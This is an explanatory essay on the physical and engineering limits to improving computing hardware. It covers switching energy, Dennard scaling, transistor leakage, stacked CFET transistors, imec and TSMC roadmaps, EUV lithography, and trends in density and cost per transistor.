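# Physical and engineering limits to continued computing hardware improvement

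## How do chips compute, and why did power become their limit?

A computer chip is a piece of silicon with a very large number of transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. Thin metal wires join them into circuits that do arithmetic. The computers of the 1940s used relays and vacuum tubes as their switches. Since then, the number of operations a computer can perform per joule of energy has risen roughly a quadrillionfold. For most of that time, engineers could count on each generation of hardware being faster, cheaper and no hotter than the last. How much longer hardware can improve depends partly on physics, such as the size of atoms and the energy of random thermal motion, and partly on what engineers can build at a price buyers will pay.

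*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a leading language model now takes around 10^26 calculations. Each is a floating-point operation (FLOP), an addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and efficiency usually in FLOP per joule. A FLOP figure means little without its number format, because an operation on 32-bit numbers (FP32) needs far more circuitry than one on 16, 8 or 4 bits (FP16, FP8, FP4).

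Efficiency makes a large difference at that scale. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles the rated power and peak speed of Nvidia's data-center chips. By those figures, 10^26 FP16 operations would take about 390 gigawatt-hours on the P100 of 2016 and about 12 on the B200 of 2024. Actual energy use is higher because chips seldom run at peak speed and, as Ostrovsky notes, less than half of an AI data center's power reaches the chips.

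### From a switch to a multiplier

A transistor has a channel through which current can pass and a control terminal called the gate. The gate voltage at which the channel opens is the threshold voltage. Chips use two types of transistor. An nMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a pMOS transistor conducts when it is low. CMOS, the standard way of building digital chips since the 1980s, pairs the two types. The simplest CMOS circuit is the inverter, which turns a low input into a high output and a high input into a low one. A low input turns on the pMOS transistor, which connects the output to the supply voltage, while a high input turns on the nMOS transistor, which connects the output to ground. Both transistors conduct at once only for an instant as the inverter switches.

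Slightly larger groups of transistors form logic gates, which are different from the gate of a single transistor. An AND gate, for example, has a high output only when both inputs are high. Logic gates form adders, and adders form multipliers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts 368 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers using 16 AND gates and 12 small adders. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second.

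The H100 is an accelerator, a chip specialized for a class of work such as neural networks. The common kinds are graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). An accelerator stores the numbers it needs soonest in SRAM, which is fast memory on the processor chip. It stores the rest in DRAM, which is denser but slower and sits on separate chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the accelerator. Manufacturers call each generation of their manufacturing process a node and give it a name such as 90 nm, N3 or N2. The number in the name once tracked a real dimension of the chip but no longer does.

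Every wire and transistor gate in such a circuit stores a little electric charge, and the amount per volt is its capacitance, C. To raise a capacitance to the supply voltage V, the circuit draws an energy of CV² from the supply. Half of that turns to heat in the pMOS transistor on the way in. The other half stays on the capacitor until the nMOS transistor drains it to ground, and then it becomes heat as well. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame put the result compactly: a gate that goes through this cycle on a fraction α of the ticks of a clock with frequency f dissipates a power of

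P = α f C V².

A gate and wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad (10^-15 farads) would use about half a femtojoule per cycle at today's 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 100 femtojoules for switching a CMOS gate in current chips, and take about 10 percent as a typical value of α. Voltage has the largest effect in the formula because it is squared.

### Why smaller used to mean no hotter

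Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation, first published in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace at little extra cost. Moore initially put the doubling time at one year, then revised it to two years in 1975. Koomey (2011) reports a measured doubling time of about 1.8 years for 1971 to 2006, and stresses that the law describes the economics of making chips and includes no physical limit. The law also doesn't cover heat. For about thirty years, chipmakers could double the number of transistors in the same area without doubling the heat.

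Robert Dennard's group at IBM had explained why. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) proposed shrinking every length in a transistor, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, by the same factor, lowering the voltages by that factor, and raising the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match. The electric field inside the device then stays the same, and the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one. The group tested this by building transistors at two scales a factor of five apart. The current curves nearly coincided once they divided the larger transistor's voltages and currents by five.

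The scaling factor from one node to the next is usually 1.4, or roughly the square root of two.

- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by 1.4² and thickness by 1.4, so capacitance falls by 1.4.
- Current also falls by 1.4. The time to charge the next gate is CV/I, so delay falls by 1.4 and the clock can run 1.4 times faster.
- Energy per switch, CV², falls by 1.4³, to about 36 percent of what it was.
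- Power per transistor is that energy times the clock rate. It falls by 1.4², or half.
- Twice as many transistors fit on each square millimeter, each using half the power. Power per area does not change.

Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Each node gave twice the transistors and a clock 40 percent faster for the same heat.

Shrinking transistors without increasing the heat per area depends on lowering the voltage too. If lengths shrink by a factor of 1.4 but the voltage stays the same, energy per switch falls only as much as the capacitance, also by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so at an unchanged clock rate each square millimeter produces 1.4 times as much heat. If the designer also speeds up the clock by a factor of 1.4, as before, power per transistor does not fall at all and power per area doubles.

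| Change per node | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed, same clock | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Capacitance | ×0.7 | ×0.7 | ×0.7 |
| Energy per switch | ×0.36 | ×0.7 | ×0.7 |
| Power per transistor | ×0.5 | ×0.7 | ×1 |
| Power per area | ×1 | ×1.4 | ×2 |

Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, projected that power density would quadruple over two nodes if voltage stayed constant.

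### Why the voltage stopped falling

The industry never followed Dennard's recipe exactly. Chips of the 1970s used only nMOS transistors, and they used power whether or not they were switching. By the early 1980s the largest dissipated over 10 watts, a lot for the time. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, estimates that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one. That saving let makers keep the supply at 5 volts for four generations, to stay compatible with the rest of the machine. In the mid-1990s the voltage began to fall in step with feature size, at roughly 10 volts per micrometer, but it nearly stopped falling around the 130-nanometer node.

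The obstacle was leakage. When a transistor is off, an energy barrier holds back its electrons, and the threshold voltage sets the barrier's height. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over. The spread is characterized by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Dividing kT by the charge of one electron gives a voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Each extra 26 millivolts of barrier cuts the leakage current by a factor of e, about 2.7, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts. No transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier can do this with less voltage at room temperature, whatever its material. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts therefore makes even an ideal transistor leak 10^(100/60), or about 46, times as much.

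In real transistors, current falls less steeply as the gate voltage drops, because the barrier moves by less than the full change in gate voltage and working chips run hot. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) uses a rule of thumb that leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. With this gentler slope, designers need a higher threshold to reduce the current by a given ratio. Thresholds were once about 800 millivolts, and leakage was negligible. By the 90-nanometer node, the best threshold for a simple inverter on a 1-volt supply was about 180 millivolts, according to Horowitz and colleagues. By the council's rule of thumb, this drop raises leakage more than a millionfold.

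Dennard and colleagues had already written in 1974 that the transistor's behavior below its threshold "does not scale as desired", and had mentioned the one direct remedy, a lower temperature. The National Research Council judged that for most systems the cost of refrigeration would far exceed the gain, though large computing centers might be an exception.

Because the threshold voltage stopped falling, the supply voltage did too. The current that a switched-on transistor carries is roughly proportional to the gap between the two, so lowering the supply alone makes the chip slow. Lowering both keeps the speed but increases leakage until it cancels the savings. The compromise that uses the least power lets leakage reach about 30 percent of switching power. Horowitz and colleagues therefore call the rise in leakage "intentional", since designers accepted it to reduce the total. Ho and colleagues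 point out that leakage did not overtake switching power by the end of the 2000s, although forecasters early in that decade had expected it to. In one 2014 measurement, it was below 2 percent of a processor's energy. Makers had kept the threshold voltage from falling, and new transistor shapes later helped. But the margin is small. At a typical leakage of 10 nanoamperes per transistor, the H100's 80 billion transistors would dissipate some 520 watts before doing any work, which is comparable with the rated power of the whole chip.

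Supply voltages have since fallen slowly, from about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometer node to about 0.7 today. Because switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, this drop has cut it by a factor of about 3.4 in two decades. Under Dennard's rule, the falling voltage would have contributed as much in two nodes. How much improvement is left depends partly on how low the supply voltage can usefully go.

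### The power wall

Power became a serious problem around 2005 partly because of leakage and partly because designers had already used up most of their margin for heat by raising clock rates faster than Dennard scaling allowed. In the late 1980s, a processor's clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 times the delay of a standard inverter. By 2003–2004, designers had cut it to between 12 and 25 times that delay, chiefly by dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps. Clock rates doubled with each node, whereas faster transistors alone would have raised them by a factor of 1.4, and power density rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. In a National Research Council comparison that factors out differences in manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its i486 but drew 23 times the power, so it used about four times the energy per instruction.

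Air can carry away about 130 watts from a processor of that kind, even with a large heat sink and its own fan. By the early 2000s the fastest chips were close to that limit. Falling voltages had partly offset the power added by rising clock speeds, but around the same time voltages stopped falling. In 2004 Intel cancelled two processors. Clock speeds, which had climbed for decades, levelled off at a few gigahertz and have stayed there.

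Transistor counts kept doubling, and makers used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on the same chip. Multiple cores already made sense because doubling the transistors inside a single processor raised its performance by only about 50 percent, whereas two simpler processors at a moderate clock speed could do up to twice the work, with less energy per instruction. Dennard and colleagues calculated in 2006 that, with a modest cut in voltage, a chip moving from the 65- to the 32-nanometer node could have four times as many processors, each about 32 percent faster, and use the same total power.

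More cores help only when the work can be divided among them. Much ordinary software is a chain of steps, each waiting for the one before, so it gains little. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which divides very well. This is a large part of why they suit accelerators, which have thousands of small arithmetic units running at lower clock rates than a desktop processor. But adding cores does not change the scaling in the table above. At a fixed voltage, each node still increases the density of switches faster than it lowers the energy each one uses, so designers may have to leave part of a chip idle at any moment, a condition known as dark silicon.

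### How fast efficiency has improved

The long-term growth in operations per joule is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. He and three colleagues found that this efficiency had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, or roughly 80-fold per decade. The trend is older than the microchip. According to the abstract in Koomey's post *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, efficiency rose faster than average in the vacuum tube era and more slowly when computers used separate transistors. Koomey later revisited the data with Sam Naffziger, a chip engineer. Their article, *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (Electronic Design, 2016), reports that efficiency rose more than ten-billion-fold from the mid-1940s to 2000. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, or 14-fold per decade.

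Accelerators have done better than that recently, although the rate depends on what is counted. An earlier Epoch AI survey found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading accelerators. In the newest fit, by Zheng and colleagues, the energy per FP16 operation fell 31 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, from 14 picojoules to 0.44, which doubles efficiency about every 1.9 years. If each chip may use the shortest number format it supports, the energy per operation fell 42 percent a year and efficiency doubled about every 1.3 years. Part of that gain comes from changing what is measured, because an operation on 4-bit numbers does less than one on 16-bit numbers.

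Google's chips show the same effect. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that peak performance per watt rose about 29-fold from 2017 to 2025. A factor of two came from comparing 8-bit operations on the newest chip with 16-bit operations on the oldest. Without it, the doubling time is about 2.1 years, close to the other doubling times. Progress was also uneven. One of the four steps between generations improved performance per watt by 6 percent, and the next improved it more than fivefold, including the gain from switching to 8-bit operations.

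All these rates use peak speed and rated power, so they describe chips running at full load. Shrinking transistors alone cannot explain such fast improvement. At a fixed voltage, each new node cuts the energy of a switch by a factor of 1.4, and nodes arrive every two or three years, so shrinking yields 12 to 18 percent more operations per joule each year. Accelerators have improved by 40 percent or more a year in a constant number format. More than half of the improvement must therefore come from elsewhere, chiefly chip design. Demand has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models is doubling every year.

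Clock speed stopped rising in 2005, but density, the number of transistors per square millimeter, kept increasing, so Moore's law did not end then, as is often claimed. Energy per operation has also kept falling, though more slowly than under Dennard scaling, and it determines how much work a chip can do once the chip is as hot as its cooling permits. Cost does not always fall as these improve, since a factory may be able to print transistors at twice the density and still have to charge as much for each one. Density, speed, energy and cost improved together for so long that people got used to calling all four Moore's law. A forecast of how close hardware is to its limit has to specify which of the four it concerns.

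## How small can a transistor get?

The gates in production chips are more than 10 nanometers long, even at the node called N2, for "2 nanometers". A silicon crystal repeats its pattern of atoms every 0.54 nanometers, so a 12-nanometer gate is about 22 repeats long. Laboratories have built much smaller transistors. Lammers's report on the 2024 International Electron Devices Meeting, in the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest*, describes an Intel transistor with a gate 6 nanometers long, or about 11 repeats, and a channel 3 nanometers thick, or between 5 and 6 repeats. Transistors could be smaller still before reaching the limit set by the size of atoms, but other effects spoil them, or make shrinking them pointless, before that limit.

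### What stops the gate from shrinking

Current enters a transistor's channel at a terminal called the source and leaves at another called the drain. Between them, on top of a thin insulator, is the gate, which controls the energy barrier that holds electrons back. The drain's electric field fades before it reaches this barrier if the gate is long, but if the gate is short, the field lowers the barrier and the transistor leaks current when it should be off.

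Engineers describe the reach of the drain's field with a length ℓ. For a thin channel with a gate above and below it, a standard approximation is

ℓ = √(ε_c t_c t_i / 2ε_i),

where t_c and t_i are the thicknesses of the channel and the insulator, and ε_c and ε_i are their permittivities, which measure how strongly each material responds to an electric field. Take a silicon channel 5 nanometers thick and an insulator equivalent to 1 nanometer of silicon dioxide, which has a third of silicon's permittivity. Then ℓ is about 2.7 nanometers. As a rule of thumb the gate should be some five times longer than that, or 14 nanometers. Thinning the channel to 3 nanometers brings the gate down only to about 11, because of the square root.

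A thinner insulator would also help, but by the early 2000s silicon dioxide had become so thin that electrons leaked through it. In 2007 Intel replaced it with a material with a higher permittivity, as Tahir Ghani of Intel and colleagues recount in *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*.

Those electrons leaked by tunneling, which also limits the length of the gate. An electron behaves partly as a wave, and a little of the wave extends through any barrier, so an electron sometimes crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to go over. The probability falls exponentially with the barrier's length. For a rectangular barrier 0.3 electronvolts high, and electrons that move through silicon as if they had a fifth of their normal mass, the probability is roughly e^(−2.5L), where L is the length in nanometers. Each nanometer taken off the gate therefore multiplies the tunneling current by 12. At room temperature,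 tunneling would overtake ordinary leakage over the top of this barrier at a little under 5 nanometers. Real barriers are rounded and get thinner toward the top, so this happens at a somewhat greater length. Cooling the chip suppresses ordinary leakage but barely reduces tunneling.

Making the channel thinner restores some of the gate's control, but thinner silicon carries current less well because electrons scatter off its upper and lower surfaces. According to Lammers, Intel's team found no loss of electron mobility down to 3 nanometers and a clear loss below that. Very thin silicon also confines electrons tightly enough to change the energy they need to conduct, which raises the threshold voltage.

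A shorter gate wouldn't pack transistors much closer together. Neighboring gates need a metal contact between them, with an insulating spacer on each side of the contact. The gate pitch, measured from the center of one gate to the center of the next, is about 48 nanometers at N2. If the gate takes up 14 of those, the contact and spacers take up the other 34, and halving the gate's length would shorten the pitch by only 15 percent. Narrowing the contact raises its resistance because the current has less area to pass through from metal to silicon. Thinning the spacers raises the capacitance between gate and contact, which increases the energy used each time the transistor switches.

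### From fins to stacked transistors

For about fifty years, the channel lay flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate acted on it only from above. That design stopped working well around 2010. In its 22-nanometer node of 2011, Intel stood the channel on edge as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three sides. This transistor, the FinFET, leaks less because the gate acts on the channel from both faces of the fin. It also carries more current for the area it occupies because the fin's height adds to the channel's width.

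Manufacturers carve fins by etching, and the width of a fin varies by about 0.6 nanometers. Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys told the 2024 meeting that the average width can't safely go below about 5.5 nanometers, because the thinnest fins would collapse. The nanosheet transistor avoids this problem because its channel is a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, which manufacturers grow as crystal layers instead of etching to thickness. They can control the thickness of each sheet to within 0.2 nanometers. The gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, switched from fins to nanosheets at N2.

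The next savings in area come from how the transistors are arranged. Chip designers usually work with standard cells, ready-made blocks that each contain a logic gate or other small circuit, rather than placing transistors one by one. All the cells in a library have the same height, and their width is a multiple of the gate pitch, so gate pitch times cell height is a good proxy for density. Engineers often give the height in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across the cell. At N2, a cell is six tracks high with a wire pitch of 22 nanometers, for a height of 132 nanometers.

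Each cell needs both nMOS and pMOS transistors, and until now these have been placed side by side with a gap between them. The Belgian research center imec, which develops manufacturing processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others, has proposed a transitional design called the forksheet. It puts an insulating wall between neighboring transistors so they can be placed closer together. Van Gerven (2025), in *Imec reworks forksheet to ease GAA manufacturability*, reports that imec moved the wall because the first version looked too hard to make.

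The complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, removes the gap by placing one type of transistor on top of the other. Ghani and colleagues put the density gain at more than 1.5-fold. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) cites Intel experiments in which logic circuits shrank by 30 to 50 percent, making them 1.4 to 2 times as dense.

### What stacked prototypes have achieved

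At the 2024 meeting TSMC showed a working CFET inverter at a gate pitch of 48 nanometers. It has since shown a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that engineers use to test speed, with about a thousand stacked transistors. Samsung reached a 42-nanometer pitch in June 2026, according to *삼성전자, 세계 최소 수준 42nm 3D 적층 트랜지스터 구현* (권, 2026). In the same month IBM (2026) announced a "nanostack", whose two layers it builds from separately bonded wafers. IBM says the design fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip and runs up to 50 percent faster, or up to 70 percent more efficiently, than its 2-nanometer chip of 2021. The speed and efficiency figures are projections (The Next Web, 2026), and the working circuit IBM described was an inverter.

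Nearly all of the H100's 80 billion transistors have to work. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, reports that a new way of connecting the lower transistor from the back of the wafer raised the share of lower transistors that survived manufacture from 45 to 85 percent. It also cut the resistance of the path into the lower transistor from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometers and raised the transistor's current fivefold. This is quick progress, but even a failure rate of one in a million would leave 80,000 failed transistors on a chip of the H100's size.

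Heat during manufacture is a second obstacle. Forming a transistor takes high temperatures, and in a CFET the manufacturer has to form the upper one without ruining the lower. This will require breakthroughs in heat-resistant materials, according to a summary of a talk by the analyst Ian Cutress on the industry forum SemiWiki. imec has made some progress with a cooler process for adjusting threshold voltages, though so far it shifts them by only about 30 millivolts. Building the two layers with separate masks simplifies the individual steps but requires flipping the wafer twice, which distorts it so that connections on the front and back no longer line up precisely.

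Keeping stacked transistors fast also gets harder as cells shrink, because shorter cells only have room for narrower sheets, which carry less current. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations of a 15-stage ring oscillator built from progressively smaller cells. At A7, the first node where imec expects CFETs, the circuit could match the speed of N2 if designers reduced the gate's stray capacitance. At A5 it also needed forksheet walls, and at A3 it needed silicon of a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor, which raised the current by up to 20 percent. imec has built working CFETs that combine the two orientations. These changes keep speed steady as the cells shrink, so CFETs should improve density more than speed.

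### Channels one molecule thick

Some materials form sheets a single molecule thick. The most studied for transistors are compounds such as molybdenum disulfide, in which a layer of metal atoms sits between two layers of sulfur, making a sheet about 0.7 nanometers thick. Their surfaces have no broken bonds, so electrons scatter less than in equally thin silicon. The gate controls such a thin channel very well, and the electrons behave as if they were heavier than in silicon, which reduces tunneling. In principle, these "two-dimensional" channels allow shorter gates than silicon does.

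In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML made both n-type and p-type transistors from such materials on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that they used ordinary production tools and that 94 percent of the transistors worked. The gates were 28 nanometers long at a pitch of 50 nanometers, both larger than in silicon chips already on sale. The result is evidence that factories could make such devices, but it does not show whether they can make them small.

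Ghani and colleagues write that "many issues persist" with these materials. Their main advantage, a surface without broken bonds, also causes one of the hardest problems, because it gives metal contacts and insulators little to attach to. Manufacturers also have to grow the films over whole wafers with very few defects.

### The roadmap to 2038

imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented a new roadmap for logic chips in May 2026. The table takes its dates and dimensions from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The letter A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer. The last column divides the N2 cell area by the area at each node.

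| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 3.2 |

Density rises a little more than threefold in twelve years, or one doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years would raise it 64-fold. If the node names were actual measurements, going from 2 nanometers to 0.3 would shrink lengths by a factor of 6.7 and raise density 44-fold.

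Gate pitch contributes only a factor of 1.2 to the density gain and doesn't change between A10 and A5. The rest comes from cell height, which halves between A10 and A3, about what one would hope to gain by fitting two transistors in the area of one. Repeating that gain would take more layers of transistors.

Actual chips don't match the roadmap exactly. Intel's 18A process, in the same class as N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometers and a cell height of at least 160, while TSMC's older N3 has a gate pitch of 45. The proxy also covers only logic, and memory cells have been shrinking more slowly.

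The dates for CFETs have changed more than the dimensions. The 2025 roadmap that Cutress discussed scheduled CFETs for A7 in 2031. By May 2026 A7 had moved to 2033. In November Vandenameele said that real commercial use would have to wait for A5 in 2036, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). The expected date moved by five years in about a year and a half. Some of that may be a matter of wording, since the May roadmap listed CFET only as a contender for A7. IBM is more optimistic and says it could produce its version in as little as five years.

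No manufacturer has announced a date for mass-producing CFETs. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach large volumes, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). At that pace, a company would have to start between 2026 and 2028 to reach volume production in 2033.

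Two-dimensional channels come at the end of the May roadmap, around the A2 node in 2041. Wccftech describes another version, with A7 in 2034, A3 in 2040 and two-dimensional transistors in 2046.

### Printing the pattern

Manufacturers print a chip's patterns by projecting the image of a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line they can print is about

k × wavelength / NA.

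NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors.

ASML's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33 and print lines 13 nanometers wide. Its newer "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 and print lines 8 nanometers wide. Both figures imply a k of about 0.32. At the same k, a planned aperture of 0.75 would print lines about 6 nanometers wide. The smallest pitches, which include the gap beside each line, are roughly 26, 16 and 12 nanometers.

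Today's machines can easily print even A3's 39-nanometer gate pitch. The wires are harder to print, because their pitch falls from 22 nanometers at N2 to between 12 and 16 at A3. A manufacturer can print wires closer together than its machine can in one exposure by splitting the pattern over several masks, but this adds steps and chances for misalignment. A machine with a higher numerical aperture (High-NA) can print the same pattern in one exposure. TrendForce's *imec Achieves Single-Patterning High-NA EUV Milestones* (2025) reports that imec has printed features at a 20-nanometer pitch this way.

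Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 cuts the depth of focus to about a third, because depth of focus falls with the square of the aperture. The wafer therefore has to be flatter. The new optics also shrink the mask's image by a factor of eight instead of four in one direction, so each exposure covers half the area. Intel plans to use High-NA for its 14A node in 2027 or 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), TSMC plans to do without it through 2029, and a TSMC executive gave the price as a reason.

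### What TSMC promises

TSMC's plans run only to 2029, but they are commitments to customers and come with figures for speed and power.

| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3 | +15% | −30% | 1.15× | 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% (same voltage) | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× | 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.23× (logic) | 2028 |
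| A13 | A14 | no figure | no figure | 1.06× | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

N2P is an improved N2. A16 is essentially N2P with its power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, and A12 applies the same change to A14. TSMC originally planned A16 for 2026. It now says that the process will be ready this year but that the timing of production will depend on customers' products. A13 shrinks every length in A14 by about 3 percent, which TSMC (2026) says reduces area by 6 percent. TSMC promises a 1.23-fold gain in logic density for A14, almost exactly the 1.22-fold gain in imec's roadmap.

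A 25 to 30 percent cut in power at the same speed means 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per joule. Spread over the three years between N2 and A14, that is a gain of 10 to 13 percent a year. This is near the bottom of the range that shrinking at a fixed voltage would give, and far below the 40 percent a year by which accelerators have improved. In TSMC's newest comparison, reported in IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), A14 uses up to 23 percent less power than N2P. The same article reports that A12 will be 2.3 times as efficient as N3P, a process from 2025. That works out to 23 percent a year, helped by the change in power wiring, but it is a forecast for a node three years away.

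Lowering the supply voltage would save more energy. Ghani and colleagues call for a transistor that runs below 300 millivolts, which would cut switching energy by a factor of more than five compared with today's 0.7 volts. An ordinary transistor would be very slow or very leaky at such a voltage, because it needs at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. A tunnel transistor avoids this limit because its gate makes a barrier thin enough for electrons to tunnel through, so they don't need heat to lift them over it. But the ones built so far carry too little current and have fallen short of the projected improvement. Another approach amplifies the gate's effect on the channel by adding a layer of ferroelectric material, which has a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. These designs are still in research, and even a successful one would probably need a channel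 material other than silicon to switch fast enough at such a low voltage.

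## Has Moore's law ended, and how have predictions of its end fared?

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on whether the term means transistors per chip, transistors per square millimeter or cost per transistor.

Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package across them, but also makes a defect more likely. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number, which he called the "complexity for minimum component costs", had roughly doubled every year. He projected that it would reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

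Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, plotted the complexity of the most complex chips on the market and mentioned cost only at the beginning and end. He split a 65,000-fold increase in complexity since 1959 into a factor of 20 from larger chips, 32 from finer lines and about 100 from "circuit and device cleverness", mainly less wasted space. He thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. The familiar version of the law combines the 1975 rate with the 1965 concern for cost.

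Transistor counts are still rising, but more slowly. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10nm silicon won't arrive until 2039* argues that Moore's law is alive, and compares a 2011 Intel processor with 1.1 billion transistors to a recent one with almost 18 billion. That is four doublings in 13 or 14 years, or about one every 3.4 years. Nvidia went from 15.3 billion transistors on the P100 in 2016 to 80 billion on the H100 in 2022, a doubling every 2.5 years, partly by making the chip bigger.

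Density has slowed further. Engineers usually calculate the density of a node's logic from two standard circuits. One is a small gate with 4 transistors in a width of 3 gate pitches, and the other is a storage circuit with 32 transistors in 19 pitches. Weighting them 60 to 40 gives

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height).

Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* measured a gate pitch of 51 nanometers and a cell height of 210 nanometers on an Apple chip made with TSMC's N5 process. Those dimensions imply a density of 137.6 million transistors per square millimeter, 1.52 times that of N7. TSMC had claimed an increase of up to 1.84 times, and many analysts had assumed a density of 171 million. From N7 in 2018 to N2 in 2025, density rose about 2.7-fold, or one doubling every five years.

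### What a transistor costs

The cost per transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. The table is calculated as if that whole area became working chips.

| Node | First production | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
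| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | 2.5 | $11.30 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15.3 | $2.80 |
| N7 | 2018 | $10,000 | 90.6 | $1.60 |
| N5 | 2020 | $16,000 | 137.6 | $1.60 |
| N3E | 2023 | $18,000–20,000 | 215 | $1.20–1.30 |
| N2 | 2025 | $30,000 | 247 | $1.70 |
| A16 | 2026–27 | $45,000 | 265–272 | $2.30–2.40 |

The prices come from HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, which draws on press estimates. The densities for the two oldest nodes are from Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* (2026), and those for N7 to N3E are from Angstronomics. The densities in the last two rows are the N3E figure scaled by TSMC's advertised gains, which are listed in 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*.

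On these numbers, the cost of a transistor fell by three quarters between the 90- and 28-nanometer nodes and by a little over 40 percent between 28 nanometers and N7. Since then it has stayed between about $1.20 and $1.70 per billion transistors. US consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 2018 and 2025, so a flat dollar price is still a modest fall in real terms.

Some people date the change earlier. Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that cost had stopped falling at 28 nanometers. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google presented supporting data in 2023. The table shows the cost falling for several more years, but its inputs are too rough to rule out the earlier date.

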